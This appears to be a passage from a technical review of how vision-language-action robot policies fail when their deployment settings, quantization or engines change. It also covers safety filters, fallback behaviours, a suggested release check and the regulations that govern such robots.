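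Suppose the correct percentiles for sideways motion are −0.60 and 0.90. An output of 0.4 then gives −0.60 + 0.4 × 1.50 = 0, so the arm does not move sideways. If the software loads percentiles of −0.45 and 0.95 from a related dataset, the same output gives −0.45 + 0.4 × 1.40 = 0.11, and the arm drifts sideways when it should stay still. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the error varies with the output. At an output of 0.8, for example, it is 0.07.

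Tai tested such mix-ups by replaying LIBERO demonstrations in the simulator. He normalized the recorded actions with the correct percentiles, then converted them back with percentiles from another suite or from mixed data. The starting states stayed the same. Of 120 demonstrations, he kept the 105 that succeeded with the correct percentiles. The table shows how many of these still succeeded with the other percentiles.

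| Demonstrations | Correct percentiles | From Goal | From Spatial | From Long | From mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 | – | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial | 26 | 4 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Object | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 23 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Even a partial error reduced the number of successes, which fell from 28 to 17 when Tai moved the Goal percentiles a quarter of the way toward those of the Long suite.

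These results do not show how often a running robot would fail. A replayed demonstration can't respond when the arm drifts, but a running policy gets new observations and might correct the drift or move into scenes it handles badly. Tai did not run a VLA or a physical robot, and he does not present the check as a safety certificate.

A developer can easily detect the mismatch without a robot by converting recorded actions with both sets of percentiles and measuring the difference. Any unexplained difference is enough to identify the wrong file, but the size of the difference is only a rough guide to the harm. On the Goal demonstrations, the mixed-data percentiles changed the actions less than the Spatial ones did but caused more failures.

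### Faults in running policies

Other settings have caused similar failures in policies that were choosing their own actions. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected published VLAs to a common testing program and tried to reproduce their scores. When they gave X-VLA the robot's state from the wrong source, its LIBERO success fell from 97.8% to 42%. They got 0% when they confused target positions with relative movements, which look alike because both are lists of seven numbers.

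One fault arose because the same rotation can be described in two valid ways. A turn of 350° about an axis is the same as a turn of 10° about the opposite axis, but OpenVLA-OFT was trained on only one convention. When it was given the other, its success rate on the long tasks fell from 95% to 56%. Choi and colleagues found each of these faults by comparing intermediate values with those in the original developers' code.

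Released files can also contain conflicting settings. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) found that π0.5's stored configuration has the robot execute 50 actions per chunk, while the documented test command uses 10. The policy succeeded in 365 of 400 simulated attempts with the stored setting and in 391 with the documented one.

*When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a scaling mismatch in the public code for FiS-VLA, a policy with a slow and a fast part. By default, training scales actions by their mean and standard deviation, but the inference code reverses the scaling with percentiles. Correcting the mismatch changed neither the prediction error nor the task results, so a mismatch is not always harmful.

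The controller's response needs a physical check. Hwang and colleagues rotated a simulated robot's base coordinates by 15°, so that a "forward" command also moved the arm sideways. With the stored 50-action setting, π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 25 out of 120. They then made six short test movements, one in each direction along three axes, and fitted a matrix *M* that converts commands into motion. With *M*<sub>0</sub> measured on the original robot, replacing each movement command *a* with

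*M*<sup>−1</sup>*M*<sub>0</sub>*a*

restored 110 successes. PEA, the earlier probing method, treats each axis separately and so cannot represent a rotation that mixes them.

### The engine can change the result

Bukhari and colleagues ran the same 16-bit π0.5 file on LIBERO-Plus with two engines. It scored 86.6% on their own engine, which matched the official software, and 82.9% on ActQuant's.

Part of the gap may come from the random noise that π0.5 refines into an action chunk. Bukhari and colleagues' engine draws new noise for every call, while ActQuant's engine reuses one sample. A robot that has just missed a grasp is more likely to repeat the failed movement when the noise is reused, because new noise may vary the movement slightly.

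When the researchers used fixed noise in their own engine, the success rate fell to 84.8%, which accounts for about half of the gap. The remaining gap was largest under rewritten instructions and image noise, so the engines may also process text and images differently. These explanations are tentative because neither half of the gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

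An engine can also crash. One 4-bit version of π0.5, made with AWQ and run on integer kernels, scored only 84.4% on the Goal suite. A single camera frame produced an activation above 65,504, the limit of 16-bit floating point, and the overflow crashed the policy server. The 68 unfinished attempts counted as failures. The 432 completed attempts had a success rate of 97.7%.

AWQ's scaling is the likely cause, because dividing activations by a factor below 1 makes them larger. For example, an activation of 20,000 divided by 0.25 becomes 80,000, which is over the limit. The frame crashed AWQ on every kernel the researchers tried but crashed no other quantization method.

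AWQ had completed 2,000 LIBERO attempts on each of two other kernels without crashing, presumably because those runs never produced that frame. If a fault never appears in *n* independent attempts, its rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval), which for 2,000 attempts is about one crash in 670.

Software can also run at a different precision from the one stated. While developing VLAQuantBench, Xu and colleagues at first found OpenVLA-OFT surprisingly tolerant of low-precision activations, but the code that should have rounded the activations in its action head had never run. Checking the number of quantized layers did not reveal the fault, because that number was correct.

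### Can recorded frames replace task runs?

Running both versions on the same recorded frames takes minutes and puts no robot at risk. But the size of the difference between their actions is a poor guide to success. Bukhari and colleagues measured it as

‖*ã* − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖,

where *a* is the full-precision action chunk and *ã* the quantized one. For π0.5, this error ranged from about 0.2% with 8-bit RTN to 3.6% with AWQ, yet all versions succeeded about equally often on LIBERO. AWQ's error also gave no warning of the overflow.

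The average error can be misleading when only a few frames are compared. In a comparison on 16 frames, 4-bit RTN had an average error of 12.0% but a median of 2.0%, because of a single outlier. A developer should look at the worst frames as well as the average.

Ho and colleagues, who developed FoldQuantVLA, instead used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two action chunks point in the same direction. Across 19 quantized configurations, its rank correlation with the change in LIBERO success was only 0.20 (*p* = 0.42). All 19 similarities were at least 0.998, so there was little variation to correlate with success.

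Their physical tests are stronger evidence against relying on cosine similarity. The SmoothQuant version of GR00T N1.7, which moved so jerkily that they stopped testing it, had a median similarity of 0.99892. A 4-bit π0.5 had a lower median, 0.98994, but did about as well as the 16-bit version. A cutoff that works for one policy may therefore be wrong for another. Cosine similarity also ignores size, so it would still be 1 if every movement were twice as long as intended.

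VLAQuantBench shows that replaying recorded frames can reveal severe failures. For the W4A4 versions of π0.5's action head in Xu and colleagues' replay test, the table compares the average error in executed actions with success in separate task runs.

| Quantized layers | Action error | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 72 (attention) | 0.012 | 98.0% |
| 36 (normalization) | 0.037 | 93.5% |
| 131 | 0.089 | 78.5% |
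| 167 (whole action head) | 0.089 | 70.5% |
| 108 | 0.125 | 1.5% |
| 162 | 0.129 | 26.5% |
| 126 | 0.138 | 7.0% |

The error separates the good versions from the failed ones, but it ranks the failed ones badly. The version with 108 layers had the smallest error of the last three but the lowest success rate. The recorded images come only from successful full-precision runs, so they leave out the situations that a quantized policy's own actions lead to.

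A comparison on recorded frames is therefore most useful for finding faults, and finding only small differences is not enough to approve a release. If two versions should be identical, any difference beyond normal numerical variation needs an explanation. The comparison should use the final commands sent to the controller, because a scaling error can change those commands without changing the network's output.

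### How many runs are enough?

A test with few attempts can miss a serious loss. If two versions each make *n* independent attempts and succeed at a rate near *p*, the smallest difference that the test will usually detect is about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

"Usually" here means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. For *p* = 96.5% and *n* = 2,000, the formula gives 1.6 points, the same figure that Bukhari and colleagues report for their LIBERO tests. They report a detection limit of 9.4 points for QuantVLA's 200 attempts, which matches the formula at a success rate of about 87%. At 96.5%, 200 attempts would be enough to detect a loss of about 5 points.

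Tests on physical robots are much less sensitive. With 20 attempts per version and a success rate near 80%, they can reliably detect only differences of roughly 35 percentage points or more. A test of this size can reveal a very large drop in success rate, but it cannot show that two versions perform equally well.

Pairing the runs task by task helps only if both versions start from the same state. In *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Islam (2026) found that they can start from different states in LeRobot, a widely used robot-learning library. When four simulations ran in parallel and ended at different times, the next group began from states 20, 5, 22 and 7 instead of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Islam used simple stand-ins for policies, so it is unclear whether the problem has affected published results.

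The test software can also shift the score. OpenVLA scored 68% on LIBERO-Spatial when Hwang and colleagues reset the random seed before every attempt, and 78% when they used its developers' seeding. When they also used the developers' simulator version, the score rose to 88%. The last figure comes from 50 attempts, so chance may explain part of these differences.

Average success can also barely change when individual tasks get much worse. Ho and colleagues tested GR00T N1.6 on seven simulated tasks, with 200 attempts each. W4A4 lowered the average only from 62.2% to 61.2%, but success at putting an eggplant in a basket fell from 92.5% to 58.0%. Gains on other tasks, including putting an eggplant in a sink, nearly offset this loss.

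### A release check

The following procedure synthesizes the evidence above and is not a published standard. It starts with the checks that take the least effort, because a wrong setting would make the later results meaningless.

1. Compare the settings that the deployed software actually loads with those from the original test. They include the network file, action scaling, image processing, robot-state inputs, rotation and gripper conventions, control rate, number of actions executed per chunk, noise handling and the precision of each layer. Then compare the final commands on recorded frames, and make short test movements to check the controller's response.
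2. Check the numerical range on the target engine. Record the largest activations on both ordinary and perturbed frames, and confirm that every value is finite. Keep any frame that causes a crash and run it again after each software change.
3. Run the tested and deployed versions on the same perturbed tasks, with the deployed version on the robot's own engine and chip. Confirm that the starting states match, and add the robot's real delay if the simulator normally waits for the policy. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. If the limit is 3 points, an estimated loss of 2.3 points with an interval of 1.0 to 3.6 does not pass.
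4. Examine the results for each task suite and each kind of perturbation, especially those closest to the robot's job. Among many small groups, some will show a loss by chance, so repeat a suspicious result on new starting states before acting on it.
5. Recalibrate the runtime monitor on successful runs of the deployed policy, and test its alarms on failed ones. Runs on the physical robot can also reveal a collapse that the simulator missed.

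A new engine version, chip, quantized file or scaling file means starting again at step 1, even if the original network has not changed.

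## What should stop the robot when the policy is wrong?

The robot needs safeguards that work even when the policy's output is wrong, such as a speed limit or a filter that changes dangerous commands. In simulation, the best filters more than halve collisions with a known obstacle. But they rely on sensor data, which can be wrong after a camera is bumped, and stopping the robot is not always the safest response.

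### Failure and harm are different

The success rate doesn't show whether a robot moved safely. A robot can put the plate in the right place after hitting something with its forearm, and it can fail its task without hurting anybody by halting in front of an obstacle.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated runs of 24 policies against eight kinds of limit. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, an object outside the task moved more than 5 millimeters, or a carried object tilted more than 15°. Limits were dropped for tasks that require the robot to break them, such as the tilt limit when it slides a bottle into a wine rack.

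The 15 policies with LIBERO success rates above 90% broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, 38% to 56% of the successful runs were unsafe. Among five policies tested there from the same starting states, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%.

These rates depend on where the limits are set, and a run can break one by nudging a cereal box 6 millimeters, which is hardly dangerous. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the task or the limit may be unreasonable. The simulator also computes brief impacts inaccurately. Fan and colleagues reviewed video of 26 successful runs on a physical SO-101 arm and judged 4 of them unsafe.

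*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changed conditions cause more collisions. The study trained π0.5 on collision-free demonstrations and ran it among simulated tabletop obstacles. A collision ended the run.

| Change | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 2.7% |
| Scene | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Image noise | 58.0% | 3.3% |
| Unseen objects | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| Starting pose | 60.3% | 4.7% |
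| Camera view | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Object layout | 56.3% | 6.3% |

With a new layout, success barely changed, but the collision rate more than doubled. The percentages are consistent with 300 runs per condition, which would mean 19 collisions instead of 8. With six comparisons, chance could explain a gap that large. The training data varied the camera, layout and starting pose, so a policy trained on one fixed setup might collide more often.

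Even with no change, about 39% of runs failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that halted, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object.

No published study appears to measure collisions or contact forces in a quantized VLA. The nearest evidence comes from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), which saved computation in a different way, by cutting π0.5's refinement steps from ten to five and removing unused input tokens. With a safety filter running, the collision rate rose by 1.75 points around static obstacles and 0.5 points around a moving one. Coarse quantization might do more harm, since it makes some policies' movements jerky.

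### Limits on speed, force and workspace

The simplest safeguards apply the same limits to every task. If the software caps the gripper's speed at 0.25 meters per second and sends 50 targets a second, it must shorten any step longer than 5 millimeters. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a fixed region, and a collision check rejects a movement whose path crosses a known object. These checks work equally well on the output of a 16-bit or a 4-bit policy. Developers have to add them, though, and not every robot has them. The original π0.5 robots, for example, had no collision detection.

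A force limit acts only after contact, so a speed limit is still necessary to soften the first impact. Fan and colleagues found that in the LIBERO runs that exceeded a force limit, the force typically stayed above it for one control step, a twentieth of a second. The impact is over before the policy can respond to a new image, so the force limit belongs in the fast low-level controller.

Fixed limits are crude, however. A speed that is safe beside a person is needlessly slow in an empty room.

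### A filter that corrects unsafe commands

A control barrier function makes the speed limit depend on distance. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 meters from a person. If *d* is the current distance, the safety margin is *h* = *d* − 0.5, and the filter allows only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a constant that the developer chooses. When the person is 0.8 meters away, the margin is 0.3 meters. If *α* is 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.3 meters per second, so a robot approaching a stationary person can move at most that fast. The cap falls to 0.1 meters per second at a distance of 0.6 meters and to zero at 0.5 meters. A robot that starts 0.8 meters away and always moves at the cap follows *d* = 0.5 + 0.3*e*<sup>−*t*</sup>. It is 0.61 meters away after one second and never reaches 0.5 meters.

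The robot's allowed speed also depends on the person's motion. If the person walks toward the robot at 0.2 meters per second, the robot may approach at only 0.1. If the person walks at 1 meter per second, the robot has to back away at 0.7.

Among the allowed commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the policy's command *u*<sub>policy</sub>, by minimizing

‖*u* − *u*<sub>policy</sub>‖².

If the policy commands 0.5 meters per second toward the person and 0.2 sideways, the filter lowers the approach speed to 0.3 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

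A larger *α* lets the robot approach faster and brake later. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets *α* to 10 per second. A robot approaching at 0.3 meters per second would then brake at up to 3 meters per second squared, compared with 0.3 when *α* is 1. The guarantee holds only if the arm can brake that hard.

The AEGIS filter encloses the gripper and one obstacle in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. On SafeLIBERO, a set of LIBERO tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 17.1% of runs without the filter and 68.9% with it. The task success rate also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked obstacles into its own way less often.

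Agarwal extended AEGIS with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a tracker that follows a moving obstacle. The next table compares the two filters in simulation. A collision here means the obstacle moved more than a millimeter.

| Filter on π0.5 | Collision, static obstacle | Success, static | Collision, six motion conditions | Success, six motion conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
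| None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 62.9% |
| AEGIS | 30.8% | 64.9% | 35.7% | 62.6% |
| Five ellipsoids and tracker | 27.0% | 60.3% | 27.3% | 61.4% |

The static result for AEGIS closely matches Hu and colleagues' result, although the gain in success is only about half as large. With the extended filter, a physical SO-101 arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs, compared with 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it. The barrier calculation took about 2 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor, so it adds little delay.

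### What the filter must sense

AEGIS has to find the obstacle before it can avoid it. A vision-language model names the obstacle, and a detector locates it in the camera image. Depth readings and the camera's recorded position then convert the pixels into a location in the room. The filter also needs the arm's joint positions to calculate the distance between the arm and the obstacle.

If someone bumps the camera, its recorded position is wrong. Turning the camera by 2° shifts the apparent position of an object 1.5 meters away by about 5 centimeters. In the earlier example, a distance estimate that is 5 centimeters too long raises the speed cap from 0.3 to 0.35 meters per second and lets the robot come within 0.45 meters of the person.

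Small errors matter more when the arm passes close to an object. When Agarwal displaced the estimated obstacle by 2.5 centimeters in simulation, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions. At 5 centimeters it kept 73%. When the obstacle itself moved 5 centimeters and the estimate stayed where it was, the filter kept only 28%.

The bump can also mislead the policy, so the arm may reach for the wrong place just when the filter has misplaced the obstacle. On Agarwal's physical robot, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. A separate distance sensor fixed to the robot's base would avoid this shared fault. The developer can also subtract the largest plausible error from every measured distance. Allowing for a 5-centimeter error lowers the speed cap in the example to 0.25 meters per second, but the protection fails if the real error is larger.

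The filter can also guard the wrong object, which happened in 6 of 624 simulated runs after the vision-language model gave a plausible but incorrect name. Such models are even less suited to judging contact directly. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested three of them on classifying the current safety state and warning of imminent collisions. The highest class-averaged F1 score on either task was 56%.

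When no command satisfies every constraint, Agarwal's program executes the policy's original command and logs the event. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a robot working near people would need a safer fallback.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can itself create a distribution shift by changing the robot's path. Hu and colleagues saw the filter push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaved erratically and did not recover.

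In Agarwal's static tests, a filter with five ellipsoids raised the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but left the task unfinished from 1.5% to 21.9%, while overall success stayed near 60%. Without the filter, nearly all failed runs involved a collision, so the filter mainly turned failures with a collision into failures without one.

A filter can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle indefinitely, because the safe command closest to the policy's may be to stay there. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle and back to the task, while keeping the barrier as a hard limit.

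### Filters learned in a world model

Some kinds of harm can't be described by distances, such as an arm spilling an open bag without touching anything it should avoid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore builds a filter on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into an internal state *z* and predicts how each action will change that state.

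A classifier gives each state a score *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative if the state looks like a failure. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the filter then learns the value

*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), max<sub>a</sub> *V*(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the predicted state after action *a*. This value is the lowest score the robot will reach even if it takes the safest possible actions from now on. A tilted bag may still be full, so *ℓ* is positive, but *V* is negative if no action can level it in time. When the policy's next action would bring *V* close to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the safest action it knows.

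Such replacements can be too abrupt. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter of this kind prevented a spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag, which is a reason to correct actions more smoothly. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image, at run time, of what the robot should avoid.

A world model can also be wrong about situations outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car heading into a danger zone missing from that data. The model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. The paper's filter, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement among them as a failure that the robot must avoid. It sets the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, as many runtime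 monitors do.

They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting states.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

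Treating uncertainty as unsafe reduced failures by a third compared with the plain world-model filter. But the choice of uncertainty measure matters. Counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty (last row) barely reduced failures further and left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues had a physical Franka arm replay 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the plain filter. None of these tests involved a VLA, and the method assumes that no visual distractions appear during operation. A bumped camera violates that assumption and might make the filter block harmless actions or miss dangerous ones.

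### Overconfident safety predictions

Confidence that the robot will stay safe should fall when the images are unlike the training data. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this on a DonkeyCar, a small physical self-driving car. A network trained on normal images reconstructs each new image, and a large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar view. The program then lowers the confidence of the safety prediction by temperature scaling, which divides the prediction's log-odds by a number *T*. With *T* = 2, for example, a 95% predicted chance of staying safe becomes 81%.

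The researchers tested the car in darkness, with blurred images, with biased steering and with delayed processing. Their method's predictions of safety differed from actual safety by 0.116 on average, compared with 0.184 for the best alternative. The method also used a separate score for faults in the car's motion, but this added little because a steering fault soon took the car off course, which made the camera view unfamiliar too.

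The fault therefore showed up in the images only after the car had gone off course. An arm working beside someone's hand has less room to stray. Comparing commands with measured joint motion should give an earlier warning of faults in the arm's response.

### When stopping is dangerous

An alarm from a monitor or filter is useful only if the robot has a suitable response. Slowing down suits a weak alarm, because it softens any impact and leaves more time to react. Pausing suits a robot that has lost track of its task but is holding nothing and touching nobody. If the arm is in the way and the path it came by is still clear, it can retreat along that path.

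A wheeled robot may need to maneuver before it continues. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested a guard on simulated navigation robots. The guard blocked risky forward moves, performed an escape maneuver and then returned control to the policy. When obstacles physically blocked the robots, the guard cut the number of collision steps by 62% to 98% and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points.

Retrying makes sense after a missed grasp, preferably with new starting noise or from a slightly different pose. If the robot repeatedly goes for the wrong object, it had better ask a person than try again, and it must be able to wait safely for the answer.

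A simple controller that moves the arm to a known posture is easier to test as a fallback than a full-precision (16-bit) copy of the policy, and it takes far less memory. Switching to the 16-bit copy helps only when low precision caused the problem. The copy may fail under the same camera shift as the low-precision policy, and keeping it ready gives up the memory that low precision saved.

Freezing or cutting power can be the worst response. A humanoid needs continuous control to stay upright, as the component maker Novanta points out in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. If a separate controller handles balance, as in Figure's humanoid, the program can stop the arms' task and leave that controller running. An arm that loses power may drop a heavy pan unless it has brakes and a gripper that holds without power. An arm that has trapped someone's hand should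 release it, because freezing would maintain the pressure.

The right fallback depends on the robot's posture, load and surroundings. Developers need to test the fallback on the deployed robot as carefully as they test the policy.

### What current rules require

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers safe design, risk reduction and information for users (ISO, 2025). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the February 2025 edition as the standard's first major revision since 2011. The standard doesn't apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public, so a household robot running π0.5 falls outside it.

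Balancing robots don't yet have a dedicated standard. ISO listed ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, as a committee draft in June 2026. According to the proposal for it, published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not cover the hazards of such machines. The draft is for industrial settings, so it would not cover humanoids in homes. The stated scopes of ISO 10218-1 and the draft do not mention learned policies, software updates or numerical precision.

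The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive, according to a notice from the Northern Ireland Assembly. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

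Under the amending law, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or convenience do not count. A learned collision filter would therefore have a safety function, while a VLA that only loads the dishwasher probably would not, even though its mistakes could hurt someone. The robot as a whole must still meet the Machinery Regulation's health and safety requirements.

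The regulation's rule on modifications could also cover a change of software or precision. The certification firm Nemko says that anyone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee, and thereby creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a full conformity assessment. An operator who replaces a robot's 16-bit policy with an untested 4-bit file could therefore become legally responsible for the whole machine, but only if the change makes the robot more dangerous. A success rate on LIBERO would not show whether the robot had become more dangerous, because it doesn't measure harm.
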